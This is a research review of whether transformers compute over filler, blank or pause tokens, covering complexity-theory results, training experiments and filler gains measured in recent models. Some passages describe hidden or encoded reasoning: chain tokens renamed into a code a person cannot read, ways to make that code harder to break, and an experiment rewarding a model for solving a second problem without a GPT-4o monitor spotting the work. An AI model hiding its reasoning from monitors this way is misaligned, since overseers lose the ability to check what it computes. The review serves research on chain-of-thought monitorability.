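Blanks still add no layers. London and Kanade proved that, at constant precision, for any number of layers there are problems that a model with that many layers can't solve with polynomially many blanks, although a deeper model can. But a reply to the blog post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* points out that if a step normally takes too many layers, a model might be able to fit it into fewer by spreading the work over filler tokens. The post itself describes one way to do this, in which a model prepares for every possible result in parallel and discards most of the work, rather than computing a result and then deciding what to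 do with it. Blanks may therefore still suit a problem that looks serial to a person.

Blanks can do more in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomially many blanks and about (log *n*)<sup>d</sup> repeats, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>d</sup>. This class is defined like TC0, except that the circuits' depth can grow in proportion to (log *n*)<sup>d</sup>. With enough blanks and a number of repeats proportional to log *n* (which is about ten for a 1,000-token question), a model can tell whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another. Together, the classes TC<sup>d</sup> for all *d* make up NC, the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve very quickly in parallel. Most computer scientists believe that P contains problems outside NC, and for those the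 model would need a chain of thought or many more repeats.

### How much a chain of chosen tokens adds

How much a chain of chosen tokens can compute depends on how its length grows with the length of the question. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, an earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, established most of the levels in the table, and later work has filled in or tightened others. The entries agree with the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. All the entries assume a fixed number of layers and about log *n* bits of precision, and the two middle rows also assume the simplified attention from the padding proof.

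| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log *n* | Only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Every problem that takes a machine with finitely many states one pass over the input, and more, but nothing that takes much longer than *n*² steps |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that any computer program can solve |

The top row may be surprising, since even a short chain sends results back to the first layer. The earlier paper had shown only that such chains stay within a somewhat larger class than TC0. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit. Suppose that *n* is 1,000 and the chain has ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can check all of them at once, testing whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, assuming the model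 always picks its most likely token, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. With a larger vocabulary, the number of candidates is still polynomial as long as the chain's length grows only like log *n*. A hundred binary tokens, though, would give more than 10<sup>30</sup> candidates. Li and colleagues proved the limit for numbers with a fixed decimal point and left open the case of floating-point numbers, which real models use.

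To reach P, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token of the chain records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Because the chain records only these changes, the transformer has to work out which symbol is at the machine's current position on the tape. It adds up the earlier moves to find that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves this for a slightly modified transformer, in which a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. For chains of unlimited length, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues that uses ordinary softmax attention.

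Li and colleagues reach P/poly with constant precision by evaluating a circuit one gate at a time. Each position's embedding stores the next gate's type and which earlier values it takes as inputs. The model fetches those values, computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token. For example, if a circuit computes NOT *x* and then combines the result with *y* in an AND gate, the chain for *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 is "1 1". Only someone who knows the circuit could tell what these two tokens mean and check them.

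A model that can choose between two symbols can therefore solve every problem in P/poly. With only one symbol, the chain would be a row of blanks, and by London and Kanade's theorem the same kind of model could solve only the problems in AC0. Parity is in P/poly but not in AC0, so at constant precision chosen tokens are provably more powerful than blanks.

### Composing a long list of permutations

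At higher precision, one standard example of the difference is tracking five items through repeated rearrangements. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE, and each instruction in a long list rearranges them in some way. The task is to give their final order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. The table traces the first four instructions of such a list.

| Instruction | Arrangement | Arbitrary name |
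|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two cups | BACDE | teapot |
| Move the last cup to the front | EBACD | Tuesday |
| Swap the first two cups | BEACD | gravel |
| Swap the second and third cups | BAECD | violin |

A model can solve this by writing the current arrangement after each instruction as a single token, with a different token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. To write the next token, it needs only the previous arrangement and the next instruction. Attention retrieves the instruction, and the MLP looks up the result in what is effectively a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The work per token stays the same however long the list is.

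With blanks, the model has to find the final order in a fixed number of layers. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of depth about log *n* whose gates have at most two inputs each. If a transformer with log *n* bits of precision and polynomially many blanks could solve it for lists of every length, then TC0 would equal NC1, which most computer scientists doubt. This argument depends on there being five items to rearrange. Liu and colleagues showed that shallow transformers can handle a large family of simpler cases, including rearrangements of up to four items.

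When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-item task, the models that answered directly mostly got about 20% of the items right, no better than guessing. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task. Because the chains also gave those models more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements at the question's token positions, without being able to read them back in. On the serial tasks, these models did better than the ones trained only on answers, but still much worse than those with a chain, especially when they had few layers. The chain therefore helped mainly because the model could build on what it had written.

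### Renaming the arrangements

The table's last column gives each arrangement an arbitrary name. Suppose all 120 arrangements have such names, and each name is a token in the vocabulary. To make a model use them, we can move the embedding of BACDE to the row for "teapot", do the same for the other arrangements, and make matching changes in the matrix that converts the final vector into scores. The model now writes "teapot Tuesday gravel violin", but each name enters the first layer as the same vector its arrangement did, so all later computation and the accuracy are unchanged.

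The names also carry exactly as much information as the arrangements, up to log<sub>2</sub>120 = 6.9 bits each. If we replaced them all with the same dot, the model would lose its record of the current arrangement and would have to do the whole computation in its layers. The proofs require the tokens to differ in a way the network can use, but a person doesn't have to understand them. Renaming the tokens works for any of the chains in this section, including those that simulate Turing machines.

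This code would be easy to break because the model always writes "Tuesday" when it has written "teapot" and the next instruction is to move the last cup to the front. An observer with enough examples could work out how the names are related and, with a few known answers, what they stand for. Since the model can keep track of its position, a designer could make the code harder to break by using a different set of names at each step. The model would then have to do extra work to translate the names, as with the add-ten disguise.

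### What the theorems leave open

Several comparisons between blanks and chains depend on conjectures. With log *n* bits of precision, the permutation example separates the two only if TC0 differs from NC1. If TC0 equaled P, polynomially many blanks could do everything a chain of polynomial length can. London and Kanade think there is limited risk that a model will use pause tokens to hide deceptive reasoning, partly because they expect TC0 to be smaller than P.

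Such expectations have good reasons behind them, but they can be wrong. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture that P differs from NP. Most experts had expected this, but the two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1 or P.

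Even if the conjectures are true, the theorems imply little about questions of a particular length. The theorem about permutations shows only that a model with a fixed number of layers must fail on long enough lists. A model can combine the permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, just as it can add up a long list of numbers. If each round takes one layer, three layers are enough for eight permutations and 17 for 131,072. London and Kanade cite a general theorem by Liu and colleagues that a depth of about log *n* is enough for every problem of this kind. A model with 61 layers could therefore, in principle, work out the final order of the cups for any list that fits in its context, without writing any intermediate steps.

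Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. In iterated squaring, one squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, and repeats this *n* times. Starting from 3 with a divisor of 101, the sequence begins 9, 81, 97, 16. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitable large divisors, nobody can do this much faster than one squaring at a time, even with many processors. If so, 61 layers would soon be too few as *n* grows, and blanks would be of little use. Li and colleagues trained transformers on a version with divisors below 1,000, which are too small for the conjecture to apply. The task was hard to learn without a chain of thought, although a single layer is enough to solve it with a chain.

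*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* points out that an upper limit on what transformers can compute also limits what they can learn, but a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them. London and Kanade tested this with parity, which a circuit two gates deep can solve. They trained two-layer transformers on rows of 20 to 300 bits. The models trained only on the final answer did no better than chance at any length, with or without blank tokens.

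The researchers then added a hint to the training data for each blank *j*, stating whether the row contained at least *j* ones. The first layer of the parity circuit computes exactly this. With as many blanks as bits, the models now learned to solve parity for long rows. Models without blanks did no better than chance once the rows reached 100 bits, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had to be given different hints. Only their last position had access to the whole row, so their hints gave the parity of the bits up to each point. The blanks provided useful space, but the models learned to use it only after the researchers had shown them what to compute there.

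## Can a model be trained to compute over meaningless tokens?

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman began this line of research with *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), a year before London and Kanade's experiment. They trained a small transformer to use a row of dots to solve a problem that it couldn't learn to solve by answering immediately, but it did not learn to use the dots this way from training on dots alone.

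### One sum for each dot

The main task, called 3SUM, is to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each digit is added separately, without carrying, so 75 + 75 is 40. For the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the answer is "True" because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do their second digits, so the sum without carrying is 00.

One way to find such a triple is to add each pair of numbers and look for a third that brings the sum to 00.

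| Pair | Sum | Number needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

No row depends on another, so a model could use one dot for each. In layer 1, the first dot attends to A and B, and its vector then holds their sum, 70. In layer 2, the same dot attends to the whole list and detects no 30. In the same two layers, the sixth dot adds C and D and detects B. In layer 3, the position that produces the answer attends to all six dots and picks up the match. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, so it needs 66 dots but still only three layers.

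Without dots, the model has to do this work at the positions of the question itself. Twelve numbers form 220 triples, and attention compares positions only in pairs, so Pfau and colleagues expected a small model to be unable to handle long lists. They did not prove this, and a theoretical estimate they cite implies that a model with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 numbers, though they consider the estimate far too generous.

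### Accuracy with and without dots

The researchers used a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's open model, with 34 million parameters, 4 layers and vectors of 384 numbers. They trained it from random weights on 10 million examples. Half of the examples had a written chain between the question and the answer that listed the pair sums, and the other half had dots instead. The researchers then tested the model on 2,000 new examples with dots only. For comparison, they trained models to answer immediately, with 25 passes through the data instead of 5.

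With six three-digit numbers in the list, models with and without dots both learned the task. The gap between them grew as the lists got longer. With 12 numbers, the model with dots got 100% right and the model without them got 66%, which the paper describes as near-random.

The comparison is not quite fair, because only the models with dots had seen the pair sums written out. The second task, 2SUM-Transform, handles this better. The model counts the pairs in a list that add up to zero, which a transformer can normally do in one forward pass. To make the task harder, the researchers shifted every digit by an amount taken from one of ten fixed sets, and only the last token of the question identified the set. The model therefore couldn't add the real numbers as it read them unless it prepared for all ten possibilities. The filler repeated the shifted numbers with dots between them, so it gave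 the model no new information.

The best of five runs with filler scored 93.6%, compared with 78.7% for the best run without filler and 95.1% with a written chain that listed the real numbers. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. The model without filler did worse when the researchers added written chains to its training data, so seeing the steps in training doesn't explain the gap. Results varied a lot between runs, which is why the paper reports the best ones.

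### A frozen model with fewer dots

To test whether the vectors at the dots held useful computation, Pfau and colleagues took one of their models, trained on lists of 14 numbers with 184 dots, and froze everything except the last attention layer. They then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots, separately for each number of dots. Accuracy rose steadily with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That is roughly what an efficient method should need, since 14 numbers form 91 pairs, about half the number of dots.

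The retrained layer might have been doing the computation itself, with more dots giving it more to work with. As a control, the researchers repeated the test on a model trained with lists of ten one-digit numbers, an easier task that a model can solve without dots. The retrained layer reached 100% with only 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. Extra dots didn't help the layer when the model could solve the task without them, so the rise on the harder task very probably reflects results that the frozen layers had stored in the dots. The test doesn't show that those results are pair sums, although the training chains had demonstrated that method.

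### What the training data had to show

The model never learned to use the dots when every training example contained dots and none contained a written chain. On lists of 14 numbers, all three runs stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. The only feedback was whether the final "True" or "False" was correct, and the model would have had to learn from this alone to use each dot for a different pair.

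Training on written chains helped the model compute over dots only if the chains showed steps that the dots could carry out in parallel. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains that work more like a person might, checking one digit at a time and dropping a triple as soon as it fails. Suppose A is 15 instead of 05. The first digits of A, B and C add up to 10, so the model copies out 15, 75 and 22 and adds the second digits, which leaves 2, and the triple fails. It then does the same for B, C and D, gets 0 and answers "True". Whether the model checks the second digits depends on the result for the first, and a row of identical dots can't pass that result on.

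Models trained on a mixture of these serial chains and dots did no better with dots than without intermediate tokens on lists of 12 or 14 numbers. Only one of the nine runs, on lists of ten numbers, scored above 95%, and it still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it hardly needed them. The same obstacle could arise in ordinary training, because people mostly write out their reasoning in steps that depend on one another. To benefit from dots, a language model would have to learn a parallel method from such examples by itself.

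In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) tried to recover the intermediate steps hidden by the dots. He trained the same kind of 34-million-parameter model on lists of seven numbers, with real chains in half the examples, and applied the logit lens to each layer. In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens were mostly digits from the question and from intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear in layer 3 and dominated layer 4, where the digits often ranked second. He then changed the decoding to output the highest-ranked non-dot token whenever a dot ranked first. This produced readable steps, and the model's final answers were as accurate as before.

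The recovered digits may be steps the model could have written rather than steps it used. Half of its training examples continued with a real chain at that point, so a digit would be a natural second choice even if the model hadn't used it. The altered decoding also fed each recovered digit back into the model, giving it the start of an ordinary chain. Bharadwaj used serial chains, and Pfau and colleagues found that models trained on those made little or no use of their dots. The model may also not have needed dots for lists as short as seven.

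### Taking the chain away in stages

In 3SUM, the written pair sums helped the model learn to use the dots. Deng and colleagues developed a more gradual method, implicit chain of thought, in which training starts with full chains and removes more of the steps at each stage. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a version of this method works for a hard form of parity. In their experiment, the model saw 30 bits and had to give the parity of 16 of them, without being told which 16. Earlier work had proved that, for large problems of this kind, gradient-based training on a reasonable number of examples does no better than chance if the examples contain only questions and answers.

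The chain combines the 16 secret bits in pairs to get eight parities, then combines those to get four, then two, then the answer. The first stage of training shows all these steps. The next stage replaces the eight lowest parities with zeros, which serve as blanks, and later stages also blank out the four and then the two. At each stage, one more layer of the network takes over a level of the calculation. After four stages, a four-layer transformer got every test example right with no written steps. Each blank position attended almost entirely to the two earlier positions whose parities it had to combine, so each blank held a partial result, like the dots in 3SUM.

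The proof relies on a transformer built for the task. Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which layer updates which positions, kept each blank from attending to others on its own level, and supplied the function that combines two bits. The model only had to learn which positions each position should attend to.

Without such help, replacing the chain of thought with dots did not let a transformer learn parity on longer rows of bits in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). The paper also proves that if every attention head can attend to only one position, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial. This limit doesn't apply to real attention, which can average over many positions, but the training result is consistent with the failures on 3SUM with dots alone.

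Staged training can also produce hidden computation without any blanks. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. The training data at first included a full chain of intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, for example, the chain would be 48, 360 and the running sum 408. Training gradually removed tokens from the beginning of the chain until only the question and answer were left. The model then got 100% of answers right, while ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1%, even with a 12-layer model.

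Bai and colleagues found that the model carried out the missing steps at the tokens that remained. At most positions after the start of the second number, the first layer attended to one digit from each number and stored information about their product. The second layer collected the products it needed for the next digit of the answer. For the answer's hundreds digit, for example, it read from the position of the second number's hundreds digit, where the first layer had stored two of the necessary products. The model thus used the question's digits as filler tokens, although each digit also had its ordinary meaning.

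The team also found that ordinary training had failed because the model lacked feedback on intermediate results. The model learned the first two digits of the answer, the last one and eventually a fourth, but never the four in between, which depend on many products at once. When the team added a second training objective, predicting the running sum from the model's internal vectors, the model learned to multiply perfectly without ever seeing a written chain. The feedback therefore didn't have to take the form of tokens.

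Chu, Hao and colleagues (*SPOT*, 2026) applied a similar idea to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took its chains of thought, replaced about 30% of the paragraphs with a single pause token each, and trained the vector at each pause to resemble the vectors of the missing paragraph. They compared the vectors through the model's own output table, which they kept frozen, so that each pause's vector could be converted into a list of likely words. In a second round, they inserted pauses in various patterns and trained the model on the completions that reached the right answer, favoring short ones. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average and the model wrote 37.5% fewer tokens. Some of that reduction may have come from the model learning to be brief, since the second round rewarded brevity directly. The pauses are readable because the training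 made them so, and a model that learned to use filler another way might not have readable pauses.

Training in stages cannot make every chain of thought unnecessary. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if filler replaces a trained model's chain, accuracy falls to a limit that depends on the task, however the model was trained. For the most serial tasks, that limit is chance. Small transformers trained with chains on such tasks fell to chance accuracy when the researchers erased the chains.

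### Pause tokens in language models

Researchers knew how to solve all these tasks step by step. For ordinary text, nobody can say what each blank should compute, so Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, instead trained models with blanks from the start. They added a pause token to the vocabulary and trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses at random positions making up 10% of each sequence. The models did not have to predict the pauses. The researchers then adapted the models to particular tasks (fine-tuning), putting 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer.

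The larger model trained with pauses beat one trained without them on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the team introduced pauses only in fine-tuning, the model made smaller gains, on about five tasks, and its GSM8K score fell. Apparently, a model first trained without pauses makes little use of them when they are added later.

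In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma models to benefit from pauses through fine-tuning alone. They put up to three pauses after every token, including those in the model's chain of thought. With three pauses, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 47.6% to 53.2%. They suggest that they succeeded where Goyal and colleagues had not because they inserted pauses everywhere instead of at random places, gave each pause in a group its own embedding, and assigned the whole group a single position number in the text.

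They also let the model delay its prediction. At each step it could output "don't know", in which case the software looked for the next word at the following pause. This raised the score a little further, to 53.9%. The model usually predicted the next word at once after "didn" or "according" and used more pauses after plural nouns such as "devices". The software inserted all three pauses whether the model used them or not, so later positions could not get information from the number of pauses.

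Training with pauses could improve a model for reasons other than extra computation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that pauses also change what fine-tuning does to the network. Without a pause, the vector at the end of a sentence has to predict the first word of the next one, and fine-tuning reshapes it for that purpose. With a pause in between, the vector no longer has to make that prediction. In a test with artificial number sequences, a small model that learned a second set of sequences forgot much less of the first set when the new sequences contained pauses, and it learned them equally well.

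Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored 1.7 to 6.3 points higher on maths benchmarks with pauses at the ends of reasoning steps than after ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues point out that such effects can occur even if the model meets no pauses when it answers. Removing the pauses at that stage is therefore a good way to test whether a gain depends on the extra positions. Goyal and colleagues had done this with models pretrained on pauses, and they found clear gains on only two tasks without pauses in the later stages, so most of the benefit in their experiments did depend on the extra positions.

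### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Large models already write long chains of thought under reinforcement learning, so similar training might teach them to use filler for computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B. The model had to multiply four-digit numbers without showing any work, but it could first write filler such as counting numbers, animal names or digits of pi. They told the model in the prompt that it could encode its reasoning in its choice and order of fillers. The reward depended only on the final answer.

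Within about 30 training steps, the model converged on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"). On a second task, arithmetic with several operations, its choices were still changing late in training. These choices poorly predicted which words improved accuracy. NATO words raised accuracy on multiplication by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 after 114 steps.

The model's multiplication accuracy rose from 42.0% to 66.5% when it had no worked examples to follow, but it improved without filler too. In a final test on 10,000 problems, it scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers the researchers supplied and 73.30% with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither difference was statistically significant. During training, filler had slightly raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the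 model was exploring several candidate answers internally, but note that more varied attempts would be enough to explain the increase.

They also fine-tuned Qwen on filler sequences and answers from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that does better on arithmetic with filler even though nobody is known to have trained it for this. The filler was either counting numbers or dots, the training covered either the whole output or only the answer, and the problems were either the full set or only those Claude had solved. In every version, Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. Claude's useful computation happens in its internal vectors, and the dots it writes are the same as any other dots, so Qwen had no equivalent of the pair sums to learn from.

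In another experiment, the filler was sensible text about something else. Qwen answered two school maths problems in a row. The reward depended on the second answer, with a penalty if another model, GPT-4o, found work on the second problem in the reasoning about the first. Qwen could have silently computed the second answer while writing its reasoning about the first problem. It got 96.5% of the second problems right, and 94.4% when the researchers deleted that reasoning. But replacing the reasoning with a single random token fully restored the accuracy, so the second answer had not depended on anything in that text.

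## Do current language models gain from filler tokens without training for it?

Several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, benefit from filler tokens without any known training to use them. Earlier models gained almost nothing, and the best-known test of them showed no benefit.

### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helps merely by letting a model do more computation. They gave an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and replaced its chain of thought with tokens made of three dots. They varied the number of these tokens from zero to the length of the longest chain the model had written. Accuracy did not rise on any set. On some it fell slightly as the number of tokens grew, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text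 in training.

On some of these sets, filler had little room to improve accuracy. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without a chain of thought. Writing one raised accuracy by more than five points only on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where it went from 28% to 43%. AQuA is therefore the most informative of the eight sets, because the filler dots did not help there even though written steps did.

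GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also gained nothing in similar tests that year, in which the models wrote out filler such as the alphabet before answering. GPT-4 scored about ten points higher with filler on GSM8K school maths problems, and did so again with a slightly different prompt, but it showed no clear gain on number sequences, addition or greatest common divisors.

### Gains in newer models

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that filler tokens make many recent models more accurate. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 mostly easy problems from school maths competitions, with ten solved examples in the prompt, and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right without filler and 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Repeating the question several times worked equally well. Accuracy rose smoothly with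 more filler up to a point, but very long filler often reduced it. The oldest model that measurably gained from repetition was Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024.

The gains were larger on questions that link several facts, which Greenblatt (2026) tested in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One two-step question asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). A three-step question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Pushkin died (37, so Nebraska, so the goldenrod). When Gemini 3 Pro had the numbers from 1 to 300 before its answer, its accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions and from 5% to 7% on three-step ones. On four-step questions, every model was at or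 near chance.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's answer and counted a response as wrong if it came with any reasoning. He put the chance that unreported reasoning had seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. Three findings support this estimate: responses were limited to 20 tokens, a much higher limit hardly changed the scores, and the model failed on four-step questions, which it could have answered with unreported reasoning.

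Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each prompt had five examples that also contained filler. Their largest gain came on systems of equations such as this one, which has nonsense names so that the model cannot recall anything about them:

bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21, what is 2·cad − 29?

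The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and ignore several other variables that the prompt also defines.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
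| Give one letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve an easier system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The right-hand column shows the best results over several kinds and lengths of filler, so its figures are biased slightly upward. On the equations, though, every length that Brauer and colleagues tried gave a statistically significant gain. DeepSeek V3's net gain on the two-fact sums was small even though counting filler turned about 9% of all answers from wrong to right, so the filler must also have turned many from right to wrong.

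In these tests the researchers supplied the filler, but a model that reasons in secret would have to write its own. Brauer and colleagues tested whether filler still helps when the model writes it, using Kimi K2.5, a later model that Moonshot trained to reason in text. They showed it examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler as shown in 71% of attempts and mostly skipped it in the rest. In the attempts that followed the format, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. Baherwani and colleagues tried the same with Claude Opus 4.5 and the word "pause". On multiplication of four-digit numbers, it scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% when they supplied the pauses and 82.0% when it wrote them itself.

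### Thirteen models compared

Other models gain little or nothing. Baherwani and colleagues gave thirteen models the same 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Each prompt included ten examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication without filler | Multiplication with filler |
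|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
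| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance. Only the Claude models gained clearly on both tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained on multiplication alone, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B gained on neither, and GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. A model that doesn't benefit from counting may still benefit from another kind of filler, as Qwen3-235B did on multiplication. Size doesn't determine whether a model benefits either. Brauer and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

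The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 13 points, but the full table shows a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. The larger figure is probably mostly an artefact of which responses were scored. Opus 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning despite being told to answer immediately, and the researchers discarded those responses. With counting filler, they discarded about 90% of responses for this reason, which left only about a hundred of the thousand problems.

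Discarding responses that contain written reasoning can raise a model's score without improving any of its answers. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems without written reasoning and fails the other 60, so it scores 40%. If filler prompts it to reason in writing on 50 of the problems it would have failed, and researchers discard those responses, its score rises to 40 out of 50, or 80%. This effect can be large in practice. When Opus 4.5 was free to reason, the researchers discarded 61% of its responses, and it scored 67.4% on the rest. When they started its response with "Answer:", so that it could only continue with a number, it hardly ever reasoned and scored 57.0%.

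Anthropic and OpenAI don't let users write the start of the answer for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't apply this remedy to those models, and their rows in the table are less reliable. Among the results with almost no written reasoning, the best is 58.3% for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, 12.5 points above its score without filler. That gain is presumably the source of the 13 in the abstract.

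Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can help a model with a second task that its output doesn't mention.

### Is it really the extra room?

Filler tokens add positions, but they also make the prompt longer and stranger, move the answer further from the question, and may affect how the model understands its instructions. Any of these other changes could raise accuracy even if the model does no computation on the problem at the filler tokens.

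Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. One reader suggested that the model might take this as a sign that someone expected a correct answer, and proposed describing the filler instead as a distraction to help it forget the problem. Greenblatt tried different framings on Opus 4.5 and found that the presence of the filler made a difference but the wording made almost none. Baherwani and colleagues got the same result when they left out the sentence about filler, with Opus 4.5 scoring 80.8% on multiplication without the sentence and 80.7% with it.

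Putting the filler before the question is a better test. The prompt is just as long and odd, but the filler positions can't attend to a question that comes after them. With this change, Opus 4.5's gain on multiplication fell from 8.9 points to 1.6, and its 6.7-point gain on arithmetic became a 1.6-point loss. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question on their tasks. These results are consistent with the models working on the problem at the filler positions, but they don't quite prove it, because moving the filler also puts the answer right after the question, as it would be without filler.

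With an open model, researchers can test whether the gain from filler depends on computation at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues put counting filler after the question in Qwen3-235B's prompt, with no examples, and then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. This made the vectors at those positions the same for every problem, so they couldn't hold any work on a particular one. Accuracy on multiplication was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler, so 3.4 points of the 3.6-point gain remained after blocking.

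Something other than computation on the question must have produced that gain. The filler may have drawn attention away from other positions and happened to suppress something unhelpful, or the greater distance between the question and the answer may have helped. Shi and colleagues, whose work Baherwani and colleagues cite, attribute gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in MLP activity, and reproduced them by intervening on the network directly.

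This result comes from one model that benefits only in some settings, and its gain of 3.6 points is much smaller than the largest gains in Claude or DeepSeek V3. Nobody outside Anthropic can block attention in Claude. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that copying the cached vectors at the filler tokens from one problem into a second pushes the model towards the first problem's answer, so those vectors must differ between problems. Filler therefore seems to help in at least two ways, and we can't tell which from a gain in accuracy alone.

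Filler can also change the form of the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animals or fruits as filler, its multiplication accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. In other cases, filler might raise accuracy by getting a model to use the right format, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would mistake this for better reasoning. Most of these prompts reduce the risk by including examples that show the model the right format with and without filler.

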